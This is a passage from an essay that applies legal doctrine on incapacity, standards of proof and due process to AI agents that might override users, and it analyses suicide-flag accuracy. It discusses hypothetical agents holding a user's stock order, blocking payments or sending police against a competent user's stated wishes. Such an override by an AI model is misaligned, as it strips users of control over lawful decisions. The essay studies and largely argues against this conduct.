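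*The U.S. Supreme Court's Ruling*, a commentary on the case, compares Missouri's evidence rule to the rules on wills. Many states refuse to hear oral evidence about what a dead person wanted, because that person can no longer contradict it. The comparison is fair, and an agent's memory of an offhand remark deserves similar suspicion. But very few 25-year-olds have ever discussed feeding tubes, so in most cases involving patients that young, Missouri's rule will not reveal the patient's values, and treatment will continue because the state prefers it. After the ruling, Nancy Cruzan's former colleagues came forward with more specific recollections. Missouri withdrew from the case, and a judge allowed her parents to stop the feeding that December.

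### Best interests from the patient's point of view

England kept the term "best interests" but changed its meaning. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires the decision-maker to consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced their choice. The Act doesn't specify how much weight to give them.

The UK Supreme Court took up that question in *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013). David James, a musician in his late sixties, went into hospital in May 2012 and caught an infection that led to organ failure. He depended on a ventilator and had little awareness, but he seemed to recognise his wife and enjoy his family's visits. The hospital wanted permission to withhold resuscitation and two other burdensome treatments if he got worse. The trial judge refused, partly because being with his family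 still had value for him. After Mr James deteriorated, the Court of Appeal granted permission, and he died ten days later.

Lady Hale, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, agreed with that result because Mr James's condition had deteriorated, but she preferred the trial judge's reasoning. Two of the appeal judges had seemed to measure his wishes by what a reasonable patient would think. She rejected this and said the purpose of the test was "to consider matters from the patient's point of view". A treatment could be worthwhile if it returned him to a life he would value, even if a doctor would not. But his wishes would not automatically prevail. Nor can a patient with capacity insist on treatment, as Leslie Burke's case had established.

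*Wye Valley NHS Trust v B* (2015) shows how much weight a court can give to a patient's own values. Mr B, who was 73 and had a long-standing mental illness, would soon die unless surgeons amputated his foot, but he refused. Unlike C in Broadmoor, he lacked the capacity to decide, and some of what he said about dying came from voices he believed were angels. The judge still ruled that amputation was against his best interests. Mr B was fiercely independent, had little else left, and did not want the life the surgeons were offering. The judge treated his religious beliefs as part of who he was, whether or not illness had shaped them.

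A court can find that a person lacks capacity and still decide in favor of what he wants. Under the English approach, his wishes no longer settle the matter after such a finding, but they remain the most important evidence of what would be good for him. This matters for AI because companies may be tempted to treat a finding of incapacity as permission to ignore the user.

### The case for ending substitute decisions

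The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, goes further, at least as its committee reads it. Most countries have ratified it, though the United States has not. Article 12 says that people with disabilities enjoy legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life. Legal capacity means being able to hold and exercise rights, for example by signing a lease. States must provide the support people need to exercise it, and safeguards must respect their "rights, will and preferences".

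In *General Comment No. 1* (2014), the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities concluded that states must abolish guardianship and other forms of substitute decision-making, including where they also offer support. The Committee objected even to the functional test of capacity, because officials apply it mostly to disabled people. A man with early dementia who signs a ruinous mortgage without reading it may lose control of his money, while a healthy man who does the same will not be assessed. The Committee also objected that the test depends on assessors accurately judging the inner workings of a mind, and that anyone who fails it loses a basic right.

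The Committee wants supported decision-making to replace guardianship. A woman with a learning disability might choose a friend to use pictures to explain a tenancy, go with her to see the flat and help the landlord understand her. She signs the lease herself and can dismiss the friend at any time. Other kinds of support include interpreters, advocates, peer groups and written plans for a future crisis. The Committee also wants protection against supporters who frighten, deceive or manipulate the people they are supposed to help.

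Many psychiatrists thought this would hurt the people it was meant to protect. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues (2015), in *Reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights*, argued that an absolute ban on involuntary treatment would undermine other rights, including the right to health. Someone who refuses treatment during a psychotic episode may end up in prison, for instance. Matthé Scholten and Jakov Gather (2018) proposed still assessing competence, but offering support first and making substitute decisions only as a last resort. Lawyers also disputed the Committee's reading of the Convention. The Essex Autonomy Project, a research group, concluded in 2014 that the Mental Capacity Act fell short of the Convention but that Article 12 did not require England to abolish substitute decisions. Canada ratified the Convention on the express understanding that it could keep them.

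The hardest cases arise when a person's will and preferences conflict. The psychiatrist George Szmukler (2019) uses "will" for someone's deeper and more lasting commitments, and "preferences" for what they want now. The woman with the shop idea strongly prefers to spend her savings tonight, but her year of careful budgeting suggests that her will is different. She may lose everything if her supporter follows her preference, but a supporter who follows her will instead has decided for her which of the two should count. That is a substitute decision, even if we call it support. A coma raises the same difficulty, because the "best interpretation" of an unconscious person's wishes is very close to substituted judgment.

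The Committee seems right that support should come first, but wrong that it can always remove the need for someone else to decide. AI systems could be unusually good at providing this support, because an agent can explain the same contract repeatedly, even when no human advocate is available. Before holding the woman's order, the agent should show her what her rent would cost over the next six months and ask whether she would like to talk to anyone. If she still wants to go ahead and cannot weigh the risk, the support has failed, and the agent should admit that any further intervention is an override.

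### How well relatives and machines predict

Substituted judgment depends on somebody knowing what the person would choose. David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler (2006) reviewed 16 studies that asked patients what they would choose in hypothetical medical situations and separately asked their surrogates, mostly relatives, to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. Neither being chosen by the patient nor having discussed the subject with the patient beforehand affected their accuracy.

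Wendler and the ethicist Annette Rid responded in 2014 by proposing a patient preference predictor, a statistical tool that would estimate an incapacitated patient's choice from the choices of similar people. Critics such as the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin (2018) compared using it to convicting a defendant on statistics about people like him. The objection would have appealed to the judges in *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz*, who wrote that individual choice is not determined "by the vote of the majority".

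Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) tried to answer the objection by proposing to train a language model on a patient's own emails, social media posts and past medical decisions, so that its predictions would draw on his values. An AI agent that has handled someone's correspondence for years already has much of this material.

Tests of similar systems have given mixed results. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and built an AI agent from each transcript. The agents matched their interviewees' answers to a standard social survey 69% of the time. The interviewees matched their own answers only 81% of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later, so 81% is a more realistic maximum than 100%. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) built digital twins from people's answers to hundreds of questions and ran 19 new studies, in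 which the correlation between twin and human averaged only about 0.2. These experiments used older models, and I would not be surprised if current ones did considerably better.

Better models won't change the fact that researchers can check predictions only against people who are able to answer, and these people are imagining an illness they don't have. Nobody can ask the retired nurse what she would choose if she were competent. A predictor that is very accurate for healthy volunteers could still be badly wrong about her.

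Patients may care about who decides as well as about accuracy. Christina Puchalski and colleagues (2000) asked hospital patients whether, if they lost the ability to decide about resuscitation, doctors should follow their stated preferences or let their family and physician decide. Leaving it to the family and physician was preferred by 71% of 513 older patients and 78% of 646 seriously ill ones. Letting a machine decide would not give these patients what they asked for, however accurate it was. Some probably trusted their relatives to respond to circumstances nobody could foresee. Others may have wanted to spare a daughter from carrying out an instruction she could not bear.

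### A prediction is not a decision

Most AI users have capacity. For them, the October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec rules out treating a predicted choice as one the user has already made. In the example Mowshowitz quotes, the model can point out that someone who wants to send an angry email might regret it later. Mowshowitz says more bluntly that the AI should warn people when they are being idiots and then let them go ahead.

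In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says that its goal is to benefit humanity, but that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. A model that did so would always have a reason to prefer its own view of the user's good. Yet OpenAI also wants its models to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. As models get better at this, they will more often correctly foresee that a user is about to do something he will regret.

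Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, argue for using that ability more actively. The group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They compare work on AI safety to the psychology of the last century, which studied illness and had little to offer on living well. A model can follow every rule and still flatter its users or waste their time. They want systems to support human flourishing rather than satisfy every preference, good or bad.

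Laukkonen and colleagues anticipate the objection that this licenses paternalism. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which users choose to let a system help them live up to their own deeper aims, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets or enforces those aims. They also think users should be free to choose a system that just follows instructions. On this view, an agent may remind a man of his plan to save for a house if he has asked for such reminders, but it may not infer the plan from his browsing and start declining his restaurant bookings. This is quite close to OpenAI's position. The remaining difference is how readily each would treat a user as having asked for guidance, which Laukkonen and colleagues leave fairly open.

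Survey evidence gives some support to the stricter reading. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed short written answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI should behave. Eighteen per cent (265 people) objected to AI that influences users, while 12 people favoured it. Many wanted the system to leave the decision to the human. However, the same category included complaints about bias, so some of the 265 were worried about politics rather than paternalism, and two people coding the answers agreed only moderately. Most respondents didn't mention influence. About a fifth asked for AI that keeps people safe, which for some included protecting users from themselves. Many of those with mixed feelings about guardrails wanted to be able to override them after a warning, which is roughly what the Model Spec offers for lawful risks.

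Even if forecasts of a user's choices became almost perfect, an agent would not be entitled to act on them. A husband may know with near certainty how his wife will vote, but he cannot fill in her ballot. Her vote counts because she cast it, and she can change her mind until she does. An agent that acts on its forecast takes away the user's last chance to reconsider. It also makes the forecast impossible to check, since nobody will find out what the user would have done.

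Rejecting predictions here is consistent with accepting them in *Saikewicz* and *Rogers*, because those judges used a prediction only after establishing that the patient could not decide. The prediction therefore did not displace an actual decision, as it would with a competent user, who has usually just typed his decision to the agent. If his climb is foolish and the agent is 95% sure he will wish he had stayed at home, it has an excellent reason to tell him so, but that prediction does not give it authority to cancel his train.

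Once incapacity has justified an override, an agent can properly use a prediction of what the user would choose to narrow it. If the woman's emails show that she has long meant to resign, the agent has a good reason to send the resignation letter she is asking for and hold only the stock order. But if she had not mentioned resigning that night, the same emails would not entitle the agent to send a letter on her behalf, however sure it was that she would eventually write one.

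## How certain the decision-maker must be

The agent holding back the £30,000 order may be wrong about the woman who placed it. She might be tired and careless but still fully understand that her shop could fail. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that she cannot weigh the risk. That would be enough to win a lawsuit over an unpaid bill, where the claimant's case only has to be more likely true than not, but far from enough to convict her of a crime.

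The law has several standards of proof because mistakes harm different people to different degrees. A judge who commits patients on little evidence will confine some who are well, while one who requires a great deal will release some who then come to harm. When two companies dispute a debt, a wrong verdict would harm either one about as much, so they share the risk of error roughly equally. In a criminal trial, society takes on almost all of that risk and accepts that some guilty people will go free.

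### Addington v. Texas

Between 1969 and 1975, Texas committed Frank Addington to mental hospitals seven times temporarily and three times indefinitely. In December 1975, police arrested him for threatening his mother, and she asked a court to commit him indefinitely again. At trial, the state showed that he had serious delusions, had often threatened his parents and had assaulted people in hospital. Addington admitted that he was mentally ill but disputed that he was probably dangerous. The judge told the jurors to look for "clear, unequivocal and convincing" evidence, and they found against him. Addington argued on appeal that the state should have had to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. The Texas Supreme Court thought it would have been enough for the state to show that its case was more likely than not true.

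In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected both positions. Chief Justice Burger, who had dissented in Mrs Lake's case, wrote that a person facing commitment should not have to share the risk of error equally with the state, because a mistake could hurt that person much more. The state also gains nothing by confining people who are neither ill nor dangerous. Burger also worried that jurors might commit someone over a few isolated instances of odd behaviour, which everyone shows at some time.

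Burger gave several reasons for not requiring the criminal standard of proof. Commitment is not a punishment. A guilty man who goes free escapes punishment, but a seriously ill man who goes without treatment is "neither wholly at liberty nor free of stigma". Burger expected doctors, relatives and friends to notice wrongful commitments and get them corrected. He also doubted that a state could ever prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone was ill and dangerous, because the answer depends on how psychiatrists interpret the facts.

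The Court therefore chose the middle standard, clear and convincing evidence, which twenty states already used. States may set a higher standard, and Rogers notes that some do. The ruling did little for Addington, since his jury had already applied a standard at least that high. Burger conceded that nobody had studied how jurors apply the three standards and that the wording might not always change the result. He still thought it worth telling jurors how much a person's liberty matters.

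In *Clear but Unconvincing* (2021), Rein argues that the Court underrated what a wrongly committed patient loses. Patients live behind locked doors, staff tell them when to eat and where to sleep, and even a short stay can make it harder to find work. Rein would have required proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The later Allegheny County results, in which hospitalising patients in borderline cases seemed to raise their risk of dying, strengthen her argument.

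Burger's confidence that outsiders would get mistakes corrected is also hard to reconcile with *O'Connor v. Donaldson*. In that case, which the same Court had decided four years earlier, repeated offers to take Donaldson in had not got him released. A law-review commentary, also titled *Addington v. Texas*, questions Burger's contrast between commitment hearings and criminal trials. Burger wrote that criminal trials concern "specific, knowable facts", but jurors who decide what a defendant intended are also judging a state of mind. About a dozen jurisdictions already used the criminal standard for commitment in 1979, which suggests states could meet it at least some of the time.

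### Turning costs into a threshold

The idea that a standard should reflect the cost of each mistake can be written as a formula. Let *p* be the probability that the harm is real, C1 the cost of a wrong override, and C2 the cost of a missed case, meaning someone who needed the override and did not get it. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C1, because it does damage only when the danger was not real. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × C2. Acting is better when the first is smaller than the second, which happens when

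*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, as in a dispute over a debt. It rises as a mistaken override becomes more harmful. Suppose sending the order would lose the woman £30,000 if she cannot weigh the risk. If holding it until morning would cost a healthy customer £300 in missed discounts, the threshold is 300/30,300, or about 1%. If blocking the purchase for a year would cost a healthy customer a business worth £70,000, the threshold is 70%. An agent that is 60% certain would therefore be justified in holding the order overnight but not in blocking it for a year.

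These calculations assume that the override works. If it would prevent the loss only half the time, C2 should be half as large and the agent needs to be more certain. A longer block has a larger C1, and if a night's sleep would probably settle the matter, it also has a smaller C2, because it prevents only the loss that would remain after that night.

The agent must also have grounds to prevent the harm. Failing to stop a climber who understands the risk does not count as a missed case, however likely an avalanche is. When an intervention depends on incapacity, *p* must account for both the chance that the person lacks capacity and the chance that they will be hurt.

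The formula can also start from a standard of proof and show how much worse one error must be than the other to justify it. Federal judges surveyed by the legal scholar C. M. A. McCauliff in 1982 put clear and convincing evidence at about 75% on average, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt at about 90%. A 75% threshold makes sense if a wrongful commitment is three times as bad as a missed case, and a 90% threshold if it is nine times as bad. Rein and Burger's disagreement is largely about that ratio.

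Burger's argument about the uncertainty of psychiatry doesn't belong in this calculation. If psychiatrists can seldom be more than 70% sure that someone is dangerous, that is a reason to commit fewer people, because the uncertainty doesn't make a wrongful commitment any less harmful. His better argument was that leaving very ill people untreated does them serious harm, which raises C2.

### Why courts keep the standard fixed

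Courts do not recalculate the standard of proof for each patient. American law varies the standard by type of case, but the state must always present at least clear and convincing evidence to commit someone indefinitely, whether the feared harm is a missed meal or death.

A fixed standard of proof protects people from an official who justifies intervening by assuming a large enough harm. Suppose a company decides that a suicide is 10,000 times as bad as a needless police visit, and that a visit would always prevent it. Its threshold for sending police falls to a probability of about 0.01%, and it can make nearly 10,000 needless visits for each suicide it prevents while still following its own formula. The company decides how bad each outcome is and also estimates the probability, so the user has little to challenge. A fixed standard is cruder, but the person affected can know it in advance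 and a reviewer can check whether the decision-maker met it.

The sliding threshold protects people whom a fixed standard would leave without help. It would be absurd to withhold a helpline number from a user who is 40% likely to be suicidal just because the evidence is not clear and convincing. Much weaker evidence is enough, since offering the number burdens him very little.

An AI company should probably use a sliding threshold of certainty for information, warnings and short delays, and a fixed minimum close to clear and convincing evidence for alerts and long blocks that the user has not agreed to. Emergencies may need a brief exception. The minimum is meant to stop the company from intervening in some cases where its own estimates of the likely harms favour doing so.

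### What a suicide flag is worth

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of users active in a given week, or about 1,500 per million, have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99% of everyone else (its specificity). It flags 1,350 of the 1,500, but also 1% of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people. Only about 12% of the 11,335 flags are right. This share, the positive predictive value, is low because the other users far outnumber the 1,500. Raising specificity to 99.9% cuts the false flags to about 1,000, and about 57% of flags are then right.

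OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that detecting a useful share of unsafe conversations means tolerating some false positives. It also warns that its estimates may change materially. If the true share of users were 0.05%, the same two detectors would be right roughly 4% and 31% of the time.

The table applies the threshold to three responses. I set the harm of missing someone who really has expressed a suicidal plan at 100. That number and the values for the harm of a wrong response are illustrative.

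| Response | Cost if the flag is wrong | Threshold | If 12% of flags are right | If 57% of flags are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message with a helpline number | 1 | 1% | Send | Send |
| Alert to a relative | 25 | 20% | Do not send | Send |
| Police visit | 300 | 75% | Do not send | Do not send |

A wrong police visit is a worse error here than a missed case because most people who express a plan do not go on to attempt suicide, and a visit would not save everyone who does. The visit can also do serious damage. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, reports that forced rescue is especially fraught for minority groups at higher risk of police violence. Some people also avoid helplines because they fear involuntary hospitalisation. If users learn that a chatbot may send the police, some will stop telling it how they feel, which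 harms people the detector never flagged.

Someone could reasonably set the harm of a wrong visit at 50. The threshold would then be 33%, and the better detector's flags would justify sending police to over 2,300 homes per million users each week, about 1,000 of them by mistake. A fixed minimum of 75% would prevent this. It would also rule out alerting relatives on the better detector's flag alone, which the table would allow.

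### Predicting what someone will do

Those figures measure how well a detector recognises what a user has said. Predicting whether the user will attempt suicide is much harder. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. If that held for people who tell a chatbot they have a suicide plan, a flag with a 57% chance of being right would mean about a 2% chance of death over that period. The chance of death that night, which matters more in deciding whether to send police, would be lower still.

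Clinicians are not very good at predicting suicide attempts either. *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians' Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) summarises a study of 89,957 patients assessed by 2,577 clinicians. The researchers measured how often a patient who later attempted suicide had received a higher risk rating than one who did not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Over 90 days, clinicians scored 0.77 in outpatient clinics but only 0.60 in emergency departments. Statistical models using all the answers the clinicians had recorded scored 0.87 and 0.76. But only 0.12% of the outpatients attempted suicide within 90 days, so even a model that ranks patients well would flag a great many who would not attempt it.

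*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed groups of patients over time, the models flagged 45% of those who died by suicide and correctly left 95% of the others unflagged. Only about 6% of the patients they flagged died by suicide. Some studies had reported far better figures because they tested their models on samples in which about half the people had harmed themselves, a proportion rarely found outside a study.

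The same data show that real prediction models are much less accurate than my imaginary detector. With 99% specificity, the detector flags people who have expressed a plan at 90 times the rate of people who have not. For the models that Spittal and colleagues reviewed, the equivalent ratio was between 6.5 and 10. At a ratio of 10 and a base rate of 0.15%, only about 1.5% of flags would be right.

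Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They recommend assessing the needs of every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm. But they cite a simulation in which weak tests were good enough for cheap help, another example of the sliding threshold. Contacting patients and following them up could be cost-effective if a test caught 17% of cases, while cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, needed a test that caught 36%.

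Asking people directly may be the best way to improve these odds. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts*, a 2022 study of 1,818 emergency patients, found that patients' own answers predicted attempts over the next month more accurately than clinicians' assessments did, with scores of 0.76 and 0.67. Asking is also much less intrusive than sending an alert. Suppose the agent asks everyone flagged by the weaker detector whether they are thinking about suicide, and their answers correctly identify 90% of those who are and 95% of those who are not. The share of correct flags would rise from 12% to about 71%.

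That calculation assumes the question's errors are unrelated to the detector's. A second model that reads the same messages would probably repeat many of the first one's errors. Human reviewers, such as those who check flags for ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, may repeat fewer. Some people will also deny being suicidal because they fear what the agent will do next, which is another reason to keep the first response mild.

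### Detecting what someone has said

Recent systems are much better at recognising suicidal messages than at forecasting suicide, although the results depend heavily on the test. The most useful evidence comes from real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) had clinicians review 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the automated results, and the clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. A language model judge had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594, so its specificity was 99.2% and 55% of its flags were correct.

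About 1% of the sampled conversations involved real risk, which is several times OpenAI's figure. If the same judge ran on a population where the rate was 0.15%, only about 15% of its flags would be right. Six cases are also too few to establish how many it misses, and its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot, but their figures show the problem clearly, and few other companies have published comparable data.

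Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, tested a safety layer from the company Sword Health on simulated conversations that psychologists had labelled. It caught 92% of the conversations involving a risk of self-harm or harm to others and passed 85% of the safe ones. None of its false alarms was for self-harm, which is encouraging. But a test with a few hundred conversations can hardly distinguish a specificity of 99% from one of 99.9%, and in my example 12% of flags are right at the lower figure and 57% at the higher. Companies will need to check tens of thousands of ordinary conversations before they can rely on a figure that precise.

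The layer was less reliable at recognising individual messages, catching 57% of those the psychologists marked as risky. This is partly because the psychologists themselves often disagreed about which message marked the point where a conversation became dangerous. A delay of a message or two is acceptable when an agent is deciding whether to offer a helpline number, but it matters more when the agent is deciding whether to involve the police.

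Other systems raise many more false alarms. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) compared two ways of checking a mental health chatbot's replies, which raised false crisis alarms at rates of 28.4% and 48.1%. In *MHDash* (2026), language models recognised only half of the conversations about suicide attempts and had more trouble identifying moderate risk than extreme cases. A 2026 review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, also found that chatbots had trouble with intermediate risk. In one study it covers, GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran it assessed, regardless of how acute the case was. Many of these models are old, and current ones probably read such messages better.

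Some messages will remain hard to interpret. One Ash user had agreed on a private code of shapes and colours, in which red meant the user was about to self-harm. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier did not react, though a sister who knew the code would have understood at once.

Even a correct interpretation of every message would not establish what the user will do. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that people can move towards a crisis and back to stability within a single conversation. Whether someone attempts suicide may depend on a phone call that has not happened yet. In *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compared a model with trained counsellors on 100 transcripts from a German crisis line, using a scale that records which risk factors are present. They note that the scale does not measure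 an individual's probability of suicide. A company that uses such a score to decide when to send the police is using the scale for a purpose it was not designed for.

The strongest evidence for a drastic response is usually a plain statement about the present. If a user writes that he has already hurt himself, is alone and is losing consciousness, the agent doesn't have to predict what he will do. It still has to consider whether he is quoting a novel or describing something that happened last year, and one short question may settle that. If he confirms that it is happening now or stops answering, the probability of serious harm is far higher than any risk score could indicate, and waiting is far more dangerous.

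## Notice, hearing and review

A high standard of proof does little to protect a user if only the company sees the evidence. If the company decides that a woman cannot weigh the risk to her savings and never tells her why, she cannot point out that it took a joke literally or missed the message in which she explained her plan. Courts guard against such mistakes by requiring notice, a hearing, a neutral decision-maker and later review. But for most of the nineteenth century, many American judges thought that officials who were trying to help a child did not have to provide these safeguards.

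### A school and not a prison

Mary Ann Crouse's mother testified that she could not control the girl's "vicious conduct", and a justice of the peace sent Mary Ann to the Philadelphia House of Refuge. Her father tried to get her out, arguing that the state could not lock her up without a jury trial, as Gillman, Graber and Whittington recount in *American Constitutionalism*. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania disagreed in *Ex parte Crouse* (1839). It called the House of Refuge "not a prison, but a school" and said that living there restricted her no more than any school restricts its pupils, and that releasing her would be "an act of extreme cruelty".

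The judges assumed that Mary Ann had been heading for "confirmed depravity" and did not discuss whether her mother's account was true. But even well-meaning officials can pick the wrong child. Thirty years later, in *Roth v. House of Refuge*, Maryland's highest court adopted the Pennsylvania court's reasoning in full and declined to give its own reasons at length.

Illinois judges were more sceptical. In September 1870 a Chicago judge sent 14-year-old Daniel O'Connell to the city's reform school, where he could be kept until he was 21. The law covered children who lacked proper parental care or were growing up in "mendicancy, ignorance, idleness or vice". It is unclear what Daniel had done (Lupton, 2021, *Illinois Supreme Court history*). He had been earning $4 a week at a paper factory, and his very poor father needed the money.

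The Illinois Supreme Court ordered Daniel's release. Justice Anthony Thornton thought the grounds for holding him were so vague that two witnesses could prove them against any child in the country. He also judged the school by its practices rather than its name. Only its board could let Daniel out early, and the sheriff's paperwork described him as a prisoner. Thornton said the law would condemn a father who locked up his son for a year, and asked how the state, acting as a parent, could have more power than a real parent.

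His view did not prevail for long. In *In re Ferrier* (1882), the same court upheld a law that sent girls to industrial schools, though this law provided for notice, a lawyer and a jury of six. In 1899 Illinois created the first juvenile court, and every other state eventually followed. The reformers behind these courts had seen children jailed with adult criminals and wanted a fatherly judge who would find out what had gone wrong in a child's life and put it right. Mack, an early juvenile court judge in Chicago, defended the idea by pointing to the English Chancery's long history of protecting children.

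Lawyers supported this with the theory that a child has a right "not to liberty, but to custody", so a state that replaces bad parents takes nothing away from him. On that theory, he did not need the protections that a criminal court gives an adult.

### Morris Kent and Gerald Gault

By the 1960s it was doubtful that children were getting the care they had been promised in exchange. About half of juvenile court judges had no undergraduate degree, and at least four-fifths had no psychologist or psychiatrist to call on.

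Morris Kent was 16 when police in Washington, D.C., arrested him in 1961 over several break-ins, robberies and rapes. His lawyer asked the juvenile court to hold a hearing before any transfer to adult court, and to let him see the file its staff had kept on Kent since he was 14. The judge answered neither request and transferred Kent, saying only that he had made a "full investigation". The transfer meant Kent could be sentenced to death, whereas the juvenile court could have held him for five years at most.

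In *Kent v. United States* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Kent's transfer from juvenile to adult court was invalid. The Court said that acting like a parent "is not an invitation to procedural arbitrariness". Kent should have had a hearing, his lawyer should have seen the file, and the judge should have given reasons that another court could review. The judge could take advice from his staff, but he could not rely on secret information. The ruling depended largely on a local statute, so it did not directly bind the states.

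On 8 June 1964 the sheriff of Gila County, Arizona, picked up Gerald Gault, who was 15, because a neighbour had complained about a lewd phone call. Gerald's parents were at work, and nobody left them a message. His mother learned where he was that evening, after sending his brother to look for him. The next day a probation officer filed a petition alleging that Gerald was delinquent and needed the court's protection. The petition did not mention a phone call, and the family did not see it for two months.

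The judge held two hearings. At the first, nobody testified under oath or kept a record of what Gerald said. The judge later recalled that Gerald had admitted making some of the remarks, but his parents recalled him saying that he had only dialled the number and that his friend had done the talking. Mrs Gault asked for the neighbour to come and say which boy she had heard. The judge replied that the neighbour didn't have to be there, and he never spoke to her himself. He sent Gerald to the State Industrial School for up to six years. An adult could have received at most a $50 fine or two months in jail for the same call.

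In 1967 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the Arizona courts. Justice Abe Fortas wrote that being a boy "does not justify a kangaroo court". The Court held that when a hearing could end in confinement, a child was entitled to written notice of the specific allegations in time to prepare, and to a lawyer, at public expense if necessary. The child also had the right not to incriminate himself and the right to confront and cross-examine the witnesses against him. The Court did not decide whether he had a right to an appeal or a transcript.

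The Arizona court trusted Gerald's parents and the probation officer to protect his interests, even though the officer had filed the petition, testified against Gerald and run the home where he was detained. An AI company would make the same mistake if it let the model that flagged a user also decide the user's complaint about the flag.

The right against self-incrimination is also relevant to an AI agent that asks a user how he is feeling. If the agent may restrict his account because of his answer, it should tell him so before asking. Some users will then say less, which is a real drawback. But Fortas cited two sociologists who found that when a relaxed, kindly hearing ends in stern punishment, the child may feel tricked and resist help afterwards. A user could easily feel the same about a friendly agent.

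Justice Potter Stewart dissented, fearing that the ruling would turn juvenile hearings into criminal prosecutions, "a long step backwards into the nineteenth century". In that century New Jersey had tried a 12-year-old, James Guild, with all the formalities of an adult trial and hanged him. Justice John Harlan agreed with the majority that Gerald had been treated unfairly, but for the time being would have required only notice, access to a lawyer and a written record.

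Stewart was right that proper procedure does not make a system humane. Many states did toughen their treatment of young offenders in the 1980s and 1990s, although violent crime was a more obvious cause than *Gault*. Evidence at the time also suggested that testing the facts protected children. In New York, where most children already had lawyers, judges dismissed 2,242 of 10,755 cases against boys in one year because the allegations had not been proved.

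### How much procedure is worth having

Not every official decision requires a trial. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court set out three factors to weigh in deciding what procedure is required. The first is how much the person stands to lose. The second is the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far another safeguard would reduce it. The third is the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of providing that safeguard.

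George Eldridge lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed medical reports and a questionnaire he had filled in. He wanted a hearing before the payments stopped. The Court held that a hearing afterwards was enough, because such decisions depend mainly on doctors' written reports and he would get back pay if he won. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, noted that the Eldridges had meanwhile lost their home and furniture and that the whole family was sleeping in one bed, hardships that back pay could not make up for.

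Constitutional due process does not bind an AI company, but these factors can help it decide what procedures to offer. Suppose a self-employed decorator uses an agent to pay his suppliers. In one week he tells it to send £3,000 to a betting site, mostly after midnight, and writes that he has to win the money back. The operator's system classifies him as a problem gambler and proposes blocking all his payments for 30 days.

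His loss would be moderate if he could still pay people through his bank's app, but much greater if he uses the agent because he cannot manage the app. Either way, he might miss a supplier's deadline and lose a job that the company cannot give back to him.

Suppose the system would restrict 1,000 such users a month, and 300 of them are not in trouble, for example because they are betting for a group of friends or were joking. If the agent tells each user what it has noticed and asks about it before restricting them, this might clear up 150 of the mistakes at almost no cost. That leaves 850 restricted users. If 400 of them ask for a human review, at £15 each, the reviews cost £6,000. If the reviewers find 100 more mistakes, each correction costs £60. The company could then offer the other 300 users who asked for a review a hearing before an outside panel, at £500 each. If the panel found 25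 more mistakes, each correction would cost £6,000.

If a mistaken block lasting a month costs a user about £400, the question and the human review are well worth paying for, but the panel is not. If the company could freeze someone's savings for a year, a mistake might cost £10,000, and the panel would be worth paying for.

The operator's interest in keeping a real gambler from losing his rent while he waits for a review also counts. The operator can protect that interest by pausing only transfers to betting sites, so the decorator can still pay for his paint. A narrower restriction does less damage when it is wrong, so it needs less procedure.

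The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that the *Mathews* test values a hearing only for its effect on accuracy. People also want a say in decisions about their own lives, even when it won't change the result. His objection is especially strong for protective decisions, because the person is being told he cannot manage his own affairs. This is a good reason to let the decorator explain himself even if he is unlikely to change anyone's mind.

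### How independent the decider must be

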